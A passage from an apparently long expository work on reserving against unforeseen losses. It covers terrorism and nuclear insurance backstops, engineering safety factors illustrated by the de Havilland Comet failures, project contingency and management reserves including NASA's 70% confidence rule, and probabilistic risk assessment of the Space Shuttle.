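A cheap guarantee may also weaken prevention, because an owner who pays the same premium with or without barriers and guards has less reason to install them. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argues in *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor* (Hemenway, 2026) that terrorists adapt to whatever protection people put in place. If so, guarding one building may only send attackers to the next, and the loss of private prevention matters less than it would for fire. It matters more for nuclear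 power, where the operator controls most of the causes of an accident. Price-Anderson limits an operator's liability, but it also gives every operator a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. In 1979, American operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants, although Three Mile Island and the fear of tighter regulation probably motivated them more than this financial reason did.

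The remaining dispute is whether a backstop prevents private cover from returning. Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, studied share prices around thirteen events leading up to TRIA. Prices mostly fell in the industries the Act was meant to help, including construction, property and banking. The economists suggested that investors may have expected the Act to impede better private solutions, or to reduce the chance of more generous aid after an attack. These explanations have opposite implications for taxpayers, and share prices cannot distinguish between them.

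Later experience suggests that private insurers can take back part of the risk if the government reduces its share. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* says TRIA's renewals brought reforms that increased private involvement. The deductible rose from 7% of premium in 2003 to 20% in 2007, and the federal share fell from 90% to 80% by 2020. Pool Re has bought private reinsurance since 2015. This does not show that insurers could manage without any backstop. Cover did not collapse when TRIA lapsed for twelve days in January 2015, but nearly everyone expected Congress to renew it.

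### Losses that fit no definition

A government backstop covers fewer kinds of loss than an insurer's capital does, because lawmakers must define the peril before the government will pay. They usually base the definition on the last disaster. The first version of TRIA covered only attacks on behalf of foreign interests, so it would not have applied to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which an American killed 168 people. Congress removed the restriction in 2007. The NotPetya cyberattack would probably not qualify even now, since the attackers were targeting Ukraine and not trying to coerce Americans. Snape (2026) warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that cyberterrorism could still leave businesses exposed.

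Pool Re has had to widen its cover repeatedly. At first it paid only for fire and explosion, and after 11 September it added other causes, including chemical and biological attacks. In June 2017 terrorists killed eight people around London Bridge, and police closed nearby Borough Market for more than a week. Traders lost income and stock, but Pool Re could not cover business interruption without physical damage. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to allow this cover, but the change did not help traders with their losses from 2017.

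Price-Anderson comes closest to covering an unlisted hazard. With a few exceptions, such as acts of war, it covers harm from the radioactive or other dangerous properties of nuclear material at a licensed plant, whether or not anyone foresaw how the accident would happen. Analysts had overlooked the poor instruments at Three Mile Island, but that did not affect the evacuees' claims. Lawmakers could define other backstops by activity in the same way, as some proposals for an AI backstop do. They would still have to choose the activity in advance and limit the amount covered, and the people harmed would bear losses from any other source.

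## Choosing a safety factor for a structure or machine

Compensation cannot undo a death, so engineers provide for much of the unexpected by building extra strength into bridges, aircraft and reactors. A *safety factor* is the load they design a structure to withstand divided by the load they expect it to meet. A floor designed to hold 30 tonnes has a safety factor of 3 if engineers expect it to hold at most 10. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but the first explicit safety factors in engineering date from the 1860s, according to *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia entry by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

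### Where the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from

American rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its *limit load*, the highest load designers expect in service. If the worst gust or manoeuvre in the design rules puts 100 tonnes on a wing, the wing must carry that load without harmful permanent bending and must not break below 150 tonnes.

In the 1920s American aircraft designers assumed a safety factor of about 2, but they had few measurements of the loads pilots put on aircraft in flight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history by two US Air Force engineers, describes how flight tests undermined the assumption. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up so sharply in an Army fighter that the load reached 7.8 times the aircraft's weight. Its designers had planned for 8.5, so the real factor on that flight was 1.09. The Army raised the requirement for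 fighters to 12, and by 1930 a test pilot had reached 9, a factor of 1.33.

Measured loads on that second fighter's tail were about two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed that the factor ought to be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another used the same measurements to support a factor of 1.5. Aircraft were regularly loaded to two-thirds of their design strength without breaking, so the Army adopted 1.5, for tails in 1930 and for whole aircraft in 1934. When the Army chose 1.5 for tails, the aluminium alloy in use broke at 1.7 times the stress that permanently bent it. A newer alloy had a ratio of about 1.5, which later led some engineers to believe, wrongly, that the factor came from a property of aluminium.

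The safety factor of 1.5 therefore reflects an opinion about ordinary flying in the early 1930s, and nobody can derive from it how often an unforeseen failure will occur.

The factor has survived partly because lowering it saves less weight than engineers tend to expect. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen calculate in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that a factor of 1.4 would cut structural weight by about 4%, and 1.25 by 10.5%. NASA uses 1.4 for spacecraft. That number came from a study of a booster for the X-20, a military space plane, and the designers intended it to be used with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted 1.0 for bending, compensating with other safeguards, such as updating a rocket's steering software on launch day to reduce the loads.

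### Why foundations need a larger factor

Suppose the load on a structure averages 1 and its strength averages 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. Both follow bell curves and are independent. The structure fails if the load exceeds the strength. Strength minus load averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.212. The structure therefore fails only if this margin is at least 2.36 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.9%. If the engineer raises the average strength to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin must be at least four standard deviations below its average for the structure to fail, and the probability falls to about 0.003%.

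An airliner is much safer than the first of these structures, although both have a safety factor of 1.5. This is because the aircraft rule compares the highest expected load with a deliberately low estimate of strength, while the factor for the first structure compares average load with average strength.

In the example, strength varies by 10% around its average. Soil varies much more, and an engineer may have only a few boreholes to judge it by. If the strength varied by 30%, a factor of 1.5 would give a failure probability of 15%, and the engineer would need a factor of 3.5 to get back to 0.9%. Engineers commonly use about 3 for the soil under a shallow foundation. A large factor is also more affordable there than in an aircraft, because a wider footing needs some extra concrete but a heavier aircraft burns more fuel on every flight. *Factors of safety* (2025), a post on an engineering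 blog, gives the example of a water tank, whose maximum load is easy to predict, so a smaller factor can provide the same safety.

Toxicologists use much larger factors because they must extrapolate from animals to people. In 1954, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that did not harm animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for humans. Regulators now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between species and another 10 for differences between people, though this explanation came after the number.

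### What the factor is supposed to cover

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than designers foresaw, weaker materials than they foresaw, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often assign probabilities to the first two. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the theory behind the calculation, so engineers can't use the same calculation to estimate how likely they are.

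Zipay and his co-authors, who worked on NASA's spacecraft, argue for a much shorter list. They say the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. In their account, it does not cover weak materials, because designers already use strength values that nearly all samples exceed. It also does not cover faulty analysis, misdrilled holes or missing components. They call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if spare strength saves a badly built part.

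The older record fits Hansson's view better. Muller and Schmid report that in 1939 a senior Army engineer considered lowering the factor because newer alloys did not start to bend until closer to their breaking point. He dropped the idea after hearing that the 1.5 also had to allow for fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal. But Zipay and his colleagues have a good practical reason for their narrow list: if the analyst, the buyer of materials and the factory inspector each assume that the 1.5 will cover their own shortcuts, they will use the same margin three times. Zipay and his colleagues found a similar habit with untested spacecraft parts. One project after another had accepted a factor of 2 as a substitute for testing, although it could not make up for brittle material or a wrong idea of where the load would go.

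Human error is the item on Hansson's list that safety factors cover least well. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* attributes the large majority of structural failures to human error and argues that safety factors don't cover it. The second claim is a little too strong, since a factor of 1.5 can absorb a mistake that makes a beam 20% too weak, though not one that leaves the beam out.

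### Designing to a target probability

An engineer can also start from an acceptable probability of failure and work out the strength required. The European building codes aim for about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over fifty years for an ordinary building. Few designers do the full calculation. The codes instead give them several *partial factors*, typically 1.35 for permanent loads such as the building's own weight and 1.5 for variable loads such as people and furniture, with further factors for materials. Committees check these factors against the target probability using typical structures. Larsen and Raju describe a similar combination of the two methods for aircraft and spacecraft in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*.

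The argument for designing to a target failure probability is that it keeps the level of safety consistent across structures. In the example, a safety factor of 1.5 gave a failure probability of 0.9% when strength varied by 10%, but 15% when it varied by 30%. An engineer who looked only at the factor would treat the two structures as equally safe.

The main technical objection is that the calculated failure probability depends on the shape of the curves at their ends. Suppose the load in the example follows a Gumbel curve, a common choice for the highest load in a period, with the same average and standard deviation as before. With a factor of 1.5, the failure probability is then 1.7%, about twice the earlier figure. With a factor of 2, it is 0.05%, about fifteen times the earlier figure. The safer the structure, the more its calculated safety depends on the choice of curve, and engineers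 rarely have enough data on extreme loads or weak samples to make that choice. Actuaries have the same difficulty when they choose a curve for losses missing from their data. More experience with structures does not help much because, as *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out, most of them never collapse, so nobody learns how strong they were.

Hansson's other objection is that the calculation may be wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they saved, but Hansson argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway. To illustrate, suppose the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, which is about 100 times higher,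 and the cost per life saved falls to about $10 million.

A defender of probabilities can reply that this is just a better probability calculation. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, agrees that the method should in principle handle every uncertainty, but notes that engineers still add separate requirements for robustness and quality checks. However, no test or record supplies the 1%, and if it were 0.01%, the lifeboats would again cost hundreds of millions of dollars per life. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. They would use probabilities to set priorities and compare safety measures, and safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

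### A floor that extra strength cannot lower

Now give the structure in the example an unlisted cause of failure that has a probability of 0.1% and does not depend on strength.

| Average strength | Calculated failure probability | Probability with the unlisted cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.103% |
| 3 | below 0.000001% | 0.1% |

The strength in the last row varies by 10%, as in the other two rows. Raising the safety factor from 1.5 to 2 divides the calculated probability of failure by 290 but the true probability by only 10. Raising it further to 3 barely reduces the true probability. An engineer who uses a factor of 2 believes the chance of failure is 1 in 30,000, when it is really about 1 in 1,000.

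Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, make the same point as Massie and Morris that a risk calculation cannot include an undiscovered failure mechanism, so nobody can work out the missing 0.1%. This seems right for a particular undiscovered mechanism, but it is still possible to count how often earlier machines failed in ways their designers had missed.

A margin can absorb many causes that the engineer never listed, as long as they draw on the quantity held in reserve. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control after an engine failed, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. Forces on board reached up to five times gravity, but the wings held and the captain recovered. The designers did not need to foresee that sequence of mistakes, because its effect on the wings was extra load.

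Wortman and Kee describe another such case at a Texas nuclear reactor in December 1995. When the reactor shut down automatically, its 57 control rods fell into the core to stop the reaction, but 3 stuck less than three inches from the bottom. All three were in fuel assemblies of a new design, which had begun to buckle with use. The rods had passed their routine test, but it timed only their free fall, before they began to brake near the bottom. The reactor stayed safely shut down because its designers had provided more stopping power than it needed.

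### The Comet

In May 1952, the Comet, made by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so the air in the cabin pushed outwards about 50% harder than usual. The rules required a cabin that could hold twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for 2.5 times and tested to twice, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company and its regulator believed that a cabin that survived this test would also be safe from *fatigue*, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

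Fatigue was a known hazard that engineers underrated. The first article on it appeared in 1837, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, and engineers were already testing aircraft wings for it when regulators began to propose similar tests for cabins in 1953. That year, de Havilland took the front section it had already tested and pressurised it another 16,000 times before the metal failed at the corner of a window. The company expected each Comet to make 10,000 flights, so the result seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

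On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified the fleet "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", but the changes did not address cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a Comet that had made 900 pressurised flights broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Government engineers then put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, including those the plane had made in service.

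Cabins built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more. But even if de Havilland's test section had been the strongest of its kind, a ninefold range would have put the weakest at about 2,000 flights. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes most of the remaining difference to the earlier test of the section at twice the working pressure. That test had stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was far higher than the designers realised, and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had never been stretched in this way. The strength test had therefore spoiled the later fatigue test, and from 1956 British rules required a fresh cabin for fatigue tests.

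De Havilland applied its safety factor to the cabin pressure, but the danger grew with the number of flights. More strength would still have helped, because thicker metal is under less stress and lasts longer. The Comet is therefore not a pure case of the floor in the table. A British proposal of June 1953 suggested that window frames might need to withstand three times the working pressure to pass a fatigue test. But engineers could not have known that a factor of 3 was enough, or that 2.5 was too little, without studying fatigue.

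### Backup parts and independent barriers

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a *safe life*, a number of flights after which the operator would repair or replace the critical parts. This works only if the estimated life is right. Boeing designed its 707 to be *fail-safe*, meaning that other parts could carry the load if one broke, and the structure would stop or divert a crack. Modern rules combine these ideas with regular inspections, so that an aircraft can fly safely with a crack until someone finds it. A fail-safe structure gives some protection against causes that nobody listed, because the neighbouring parts take up the load whether the first one broke from fatigue, corrosion or a dropped tool.

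*Redundancy* applies the same idea to whole machines. Suppose a cooling pump has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If failures are independent, the chance that two pumps both fail is 0.01%, and the chance that three all fail is 0.0001%. Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops every pump at once, such as a flood or a mistake in the maintenance manual. That cause alone has a probability of 0.05%. The chance that two pumps both fail is now 0.059%, and a third pump reduces the chance of total failure only to 0.050%. Adding more pumps can't reduce it below the probability of the shared cause, just as adding strength couldn't reduce the chance of failure below the probability of the unlisted cause.

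Investigators found nearly identical damage to the turbine shafts in all four of the Comet's engines. The damage had a common cause. When the cabin burst, the wing pitched suddenly nose-down with the engines still running, and the twist broke or cracked each shaft. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup diesel generators.

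*Diversity* reduces the problem by using backups that work in different ways, such as one electric pump and one driven by steam. A fault in the electrical supply would leave the steam pump running, though a flood might still stop both. Engineers also arrange different kinds of protection one behind another, which they call *defence in depth*. Hansson gives the example of Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, in which a copper canister holds the waste, clay surrounds the canister, and deep rock surrounds the clay. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, the whole series would be unnecessary. But if the copper fails for a reason nobody has thought of, the clay may still hold, because it is a different material doing a different job.

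Barriers with no physical weakness in common can also depend on each other, because confidence in one can make people less willing to pay for another. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Hansson writes that people therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and that this is why it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Outdated regulations, which required even fewer boats, were probably as much to blame, but confidence in the hull made it easier to accept too few.

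## Holding back money, time and mass in a project

People who build a bridge or a spacecraft need spare strength in what they build. They also need spare money and time, because suppliers deliver late, tests fail, and unplanned work turns up. Project managers usually provide for this with two funds. The project manager controls the *contingency*, which is money for risks on the project's list. Someone above the project manager controls the *management reserve*, which is money for risks that nobody has listed.

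### The two funds in a project budget

Suppose a firm plans to build a small satellite for 100, and its team lists three risks.

| Risk | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery arrives late | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| The satellite fails its vibration test | 20% | 15 | 3 |
| The software needs rewriting | 50% | 8 | 4 |

The expected costs add up to 10, so the firm sets its contingency at 10. *A model to develop and use risk contingency reserve*, a paper on the website of the Project Management Institute (PMI), uses the same method, multiplying each risk's probability by its impact. This method gives only a best estimate. If the risks are independent, there is a 32% chance that they will cost more than 10. A contingency of 18 would reduce that chance to 13%.

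The firm's director then adds a management reserve of 11, a tenth of the 110 budgeted so far, bringing the total to 121. Under PMI's definition, quoted by the project-management site MPUG, this money is for "unforeseen work that is within scope of the project" and sits outside the baseline used to judge the project's performance. If the satellite fails its vibration test, the manager pays for repairs out of contingency. If a new export rule that nobody had listed forces the team to redesign the radio, the manager has to ask the director for money from the reserve. If the customer wants a second camera, neither fund should cover it, because the customer has changed the order.

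The names of these funds vary. Hopkinson (2023), in *Budgeting for Cost Risk*, calls the manager's fund a "risk reserve" and uses "management contingency" for a separate fund. According to US Department of Energy guidance, the department's contractors take their management reserve out of the negotiated contract price, so the contractor holds the money. Anyone reading a project budget should therefore check who can release each fund.

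A contingency calculated from a list of risks also depends on who wrote the list. Dillon, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process*, looked at seven projects at NASA's Goddard centre in the same risk class and at the same stage. Over two years the teams recorded 2, 4, 17, 21, 26, 65 and 121 risks. Projects do differ, but it is hard to believe that one of these faced sixty times as many risks as another. A management reserve set at a tenth of the budget makes this slightly worse, because the team with the shortest list gets the smallest reserve for the risks it left out.

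### Allowances for mass

Spacecraft designers also have to ration mass, since a rocket can lift only so much and changing rockets late in a project is very expensive. Parts tend to get heavier as designers fill in the details, so engineers add a *mass growth allowance* to each part, based on the type of part and how mature its design is. The 2006 edition of the American standard recommended 25% for a battery whose mass was only an estimate, and 60% for wiring. The allowance shrinks as drawings replace estimates, and disappears once someone has weighed the part. AIAA published the current edition, *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems*, in 2015 and reaffirmed it in 2019. The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties*, a checklist for people who oversee contractors, calls for evidence of each part's maturity at every major review, so that designers can't shrink an allowance just because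 time has passed.

Engineers add a margin for the whole spacecraft on top of these allowances. Suppose the parts add up to 800 kg and the allowances average 15%, so the predicted mass is 920 kg. If the rocket can lift 1,150 kg, the margin is 230 kg, or 25% of the predicted mass. By the time the design is nearly final, the parts add up to 900 kg, but the allowances have fallen to 5%, so the predicted mass is 945 kg. The parts have gained 100 kg, but the margin has shrunk by only 25 kg because the allowances absorbed the rest. NASA's centres have different rules for this margin, but they typically ask for about 25–30% in early studies and 10–15% when the detailed design is complete.

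The growth allowance roughly corresponds to contingency, and the margin to management reserve. The recommended allowances have often been too small. In satellites built for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, actual growth exceeded the recommended allowances for most types of hardware. Part of the excess came from changes to the satellites' requirements, which the allowances do not cover. If the margin has to absorb such changes, less of it is left for surprises.

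### NASA's 70% rule

NASA sets money and time aside together. For a project expected to cost more than $250 million, analysts build a schedule in which each task has a cost and an uncertain length, add the listed risks, and simulate the project thousands of times. The *joint confidence level* is the share of simulations that finish within both a given cost and a given date. If 80% of simulations stay within budget and 80% finish on time, only 60% may do both, because the ones that run over budget may not be the ones that run late.

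NASA requires its directorates to budget such a project at 70% joint confidence when they approve it for construction, and to fund it at no less than 50%. Officials can approve lower figures if they justify them in writing. The current rules date from 2021, but NASA already budgeted projects at 70% under earlier editions. Their nominal expiry date was 3 August 2026, though NASA often keeps directives on its list long past such dates.

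Suppose the simulations reach 50% joint confidence at $900 million and 70% at $1 billion. The project manager signs an agreement to deliver for $900 million, including a reserve that the manager controls. NASA commits to Congress that the project will cost no more than $1 billion, and headquarters can hold the other $100 million. NASA must notify Congress if it expects development costs to exceed the commitment by 15%. If the expected overrun reaches 30%, NASA must set a new baseline and Congress must reauthorise the project.

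The $100 million takes the place of a management reserve, and headquarters can spend it on a surprise. But its size comes from the same simulation as the manager's budget, so a hazard missing from the simulation makes both figures too low. The simulation's inputs can also be poor. NASA's inspector general examined nine of these analyses in depth and found significant weaknesses in five of them, involving scheduling, risk assessment and cost estimating.

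### The record

Analysts later estimated that before the 70% rule, NASA had typically budgeted its missions at about 20% confidence. Benjamin and colleagues list some of the results, adjusted for inflation. Apollo cost three times its preliminary estimate, and by 2013 the expected cost of the James Webb Space Telescope had risen 3.6-fold. Their ratios for the Space Shuttle (4.6) and the Hubble telescope (3.3) include decades of operation, so they probably exaggerate the original error. They also cite a 2009 analysis of 34 missions by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which found that projects of every size underestimated their costs and that "reserve estimation accuracy has not improved in the last 20 years".

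More recent figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects that had finished or nearly finished development since 2009. Thirty of them stayed less than 15% over their baselines. If every baseline had been an accurate 70% estimate, at least 37 should have had no overrun. The comparison is a little unfair to the 70% rule, because some of these projects set their baselines before it existed, but it gives no support to the idea that projects under the rule stay within their baselines 70% of the time.

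A few projects account for much of the overrun. Three projects in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, together overran by nearly $7 billion, almost half the total for all 53 projects. GAO found the same pattern in the construction of American nuclear weapons facilities, where two of 16 projects accounted for about 80% of the overrun.

The yearly total of cost overruns can fall even if nobody has become better at estimating. GAO's *NASA* (2026) puts the combined overrun of the 18 projects then in development at $4.7 billion, of which the Orion crew capsule accounts for about $3.5 billion. Orion flew in April 2026 and will leave the next count, so the total should fall sharply. Cancellations also lower the total. NASA has dropped an upgraded version of its Moon rocket that was heading for a $229 million overrun, and GAO will no longer include it.

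### Sizing a reserve from past overruns

*Reference-class forecasting* sets a reserve without listing individual risks. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, called the reference class, records how far each ran over its estimate, and adds enough to the new estimate to have covered the overrun in a chosen share of those projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for Britain's Department for Transport in 2004.

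Suppose a city estimates that a tunnel will cost 100, and finds twenty similar tunnels with these cost overruns, in per cent: −5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 70, 110 and 200. To be 80% confident of staying within budget, the city must allow for an overrun as large as the sixteenth smallest of the twenty. That overrun is 40%, so the city budgets 140.

| Confidence | Past projects covered | Addition to the estimate |
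|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 20 | 15% |
| 70% | 14 of 20 | 30% |
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 40% |
| 90% | 18 of 20 | 70% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 110% |

The overruns include the cost of every surprise those projects met, whether or not anyone had listed it. Lloyd's suggested the same approach, counting past surprises such as asbestos, but an insurer may have three cases while a transport ministry can have hundreds. The 95% figure at the top of the table is still weak because it comes from a single tunnel. The city's estimate must also come from the same project stage as the old ones. If those already included contingency, the city's should too, or it will omit an amount that they counted.

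The choice of confidence level depends on who pays for the overruns. The average overrun in the example is 33%, above the 15% that covers half the projects, because a few very large overruns raise the average. A government that funded all twenty tunnels at 50% confidence would run out of money on the programme as a whole, and at 70% it would still be slightly short.

The first practical use was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added about 25%, which made £320 million. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 40%, for a total of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance. The line that Edinburgh opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned routes and cost £776 million. The routes differ too much for a direct comparison, but one project in five should exceed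 even an 80% figure, possibly by a lot.

The UK Treasury has a related method for *optimism bias*, the tendency of planners to underestimate costs and delays. Its guidance drew on the consultants Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects, and gave a range of additions to capital costs for each type of project, including 2% to 24% for a standard building, 6% to 66% for unusual civil engineering and 10% to 200% for developing new equipment. A department starts at the top of the range and reduces the addition as it deals with the causes of past overruns. For example, a standard building estimated at £100 million starts with an extra £24 million, which the department can reduce to £12 million if it has dealt with the causes of half of the past overrun.

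Project teams often object that their project differs from those in the reference class. Sometimes they are right, and the Treasury allows reductions for teams that can show it. But a team arguing for a reduction usually also wants its project approved, so someone else should judge the argument. The objection is much stronger for the first project of its kind, because any reference class is then a loose analogy.

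### How reserves disappear

Reserves are easy to cut in budget talks because nobody can say what they will be spent on. A project leader quoted in PMI's *Safety in numbers* complains that sponsors want to eliminate contingencies, especially because these are poorly defined at the start.

An organisation can also keep a reserve on paper without funding it. NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) says that if there is no money for the reserve held above project level, officials can accept a lower confidence level, plan to ask for more money later, or point to uncommitted money elsewhere in the same programme. NASA prefers not to use the last option, and its finance office has to check that nobody has pledged the same money twice. The guidance gives three Artemis projects as examples: the Gateway space station, the lunar landing system and a launch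 tower. By spring 2026, NASA had paused Gateway, stopped work on the tower and put the landing system's cost and schedule under review. Projects that depend on one another tend to run late together, so spare money in a related project is least likely to be available when it is needed.

Managers may also spend a reserve too early, on work they should have budgeted for. Suppose a project has a budget of 100 for planned work and another 20 in reserve. Halfway through the work, managers have spent 15 of the reserve. The remaining 5 is only 10% of the work still to do, and the second half includes assembly and testing, when faults in how parts work together tend to show up. Managers would see this problem if they compared the reserve with the remaining work at each review.

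Giving a project manager too much reserve causes the opposite problem. If each of the twenty tunnels cost 100 before overruns and had a reserve of 40, the reserves would total 800, enough to pay the combined overruns of 660 if money could move between projects. But if every manager spends at least the full 40, sixteen projects spend 640 and the other four spend 430, for a total of 1,070. Shinn, of NASA's Goddard centre, asks whether there is a "sweet spot" at which reserves reduce risk without encouraging spending. Holding part of the reserve at a level above the project helps, provided that projects return what they don't spend. NASA launched its IMAP probe in September 2025, three months ahead of the committed date, and moved $22.2 million of unused development reserve into the same mission's operating budget. A little over half paid for operating cost increases that NASA had already identified,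 and the rest became operating reserve.

Finally, people can apply the same percentage to every project out of habit. The National Academies list earlier advice to NASA to increase cost reserves and to replace blanket percentages with reserves matched to each project's risk. The second recommendation is better, because a flat 25% is too much for a copy of an existing satellite and probably too little for a new type of telescope.

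### Why project reserves can be tested

Organisations can measure the overrun on every finished project, and most survive a bad one. They can delay the launch, remove an instrument or ask for more money, and then use the overrun figure in the next estimate. If an agency sets its reserves at 80% confidence, about 16 of 20 projects should stay within them. If only 10 do, the agency has almost certainly been overconfident, because an accurate forecaster would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time (if the projects are independent). But ten years without a loss provide almost no evidence about a 1-in-200-year loss. Benjamin and colleagues make a similar contrast with accident probabilities, which nobody can observe directly in a new system.

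The data have to include cancelled projects, or the reference class will look better than it should. Planners also have to use the data. The missions that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied had produced clear overrun figures for twenty years, yet reserves had not become more accurate. Benjamin and colleagues quote NASA's inspector general, who blamed a culture of over-optimism, among other causes. Low estimates also help projects win approval, and the people who make them have often moved on by the time the final cost is known.

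## Adding a margin for missing accident causes to a risk calculation

NASA expects its projects to carry spare money, time and mass. It also limits the probability that a new spacecraft will kill its crew. But in 2014, Benjamin and colleagues found that NASA did not require any margin between that limit and the probability engineers had calculated. American policies for nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons did not require one either. To size the margin they wanted to add, Benjamin and colleagues used past accidents to estimate how much risk such calculations usually leave out.

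### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

*Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, a NASA presentation, sums up probabilistic risk assessment in three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts first list events that could start an accident, such as a fuel leak. For each event, they draw an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail, and pick out the branches that end in disaster. They then use a *fault tree* to break each safeguard's failure into smaller failures, until they reach parts with a known failure rate.

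Suppose a new capsule has a 2% chance of a fuel leak on each flight. A shut-off valve should stop the leak, but the valve has a 3% chance of jamming and its sensor has a 2% chance of missing the leak, so the safeguard fails about 5% of the time. The chance of losing the crew this way is 2% × 5%, or about 1 in 1,000. Analysts do the same calculation for two other accidents and add up the results.

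| Accident sequence | Chance that it starts | Chance that the safeguard fails | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel leaks and the shut-off fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Debris hits the heat shield and breaks through | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The main parachute tangles and the reserve fails | 1 in 250 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 750 |
| All listed sequences | | | 1 in 300 |

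The 1 in 300 is the capsule's *known risk*. Even if that total is wrong, the engineers can use the table to see that parachutes are the largest of the three dangers and to compare designs. But the total includes nothing for causes that nobody listed, just as the insurer's reserve included nothing for the flooring glue.

Analysts usually give each input a range and carry the ranges through to the total. The final range covers only uncertainty about the listed causes, so it does not account for missing ones. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, warn that this practice can mislead managers into thinking that the analysts have dealt with uncertainty.

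The missing causes often involve one part of a machine damaging another in a way its designers never intended. Testing each part separately can miss this, and full tests in flight conditions cost too much to repeat hundreds of times. Analysts also have limited time. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) note in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that modelling effort tends to fall off once the answer looks good enough to convince reviewers. A total risk estimate just inside the limit is therefore somewhat suspect.

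### The Space Shuttle's estimated and actual risk

The Shuttle is the best place to look for the size of the omission, because analysts estimated its risk repeatedly over almost thirty years.

| Year | Estimated chance of losing the crew on a flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | The same approach with more use of data |
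| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | A similar assessment, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | Full assessments, made after the second fatal accident |

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, but the early flights were more dangerous than that average suggests. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the last full risk assessment, which reflected thirty years of flying, to recalculate the risk for the Shuttle's design at key earlier flights. The estimated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12.

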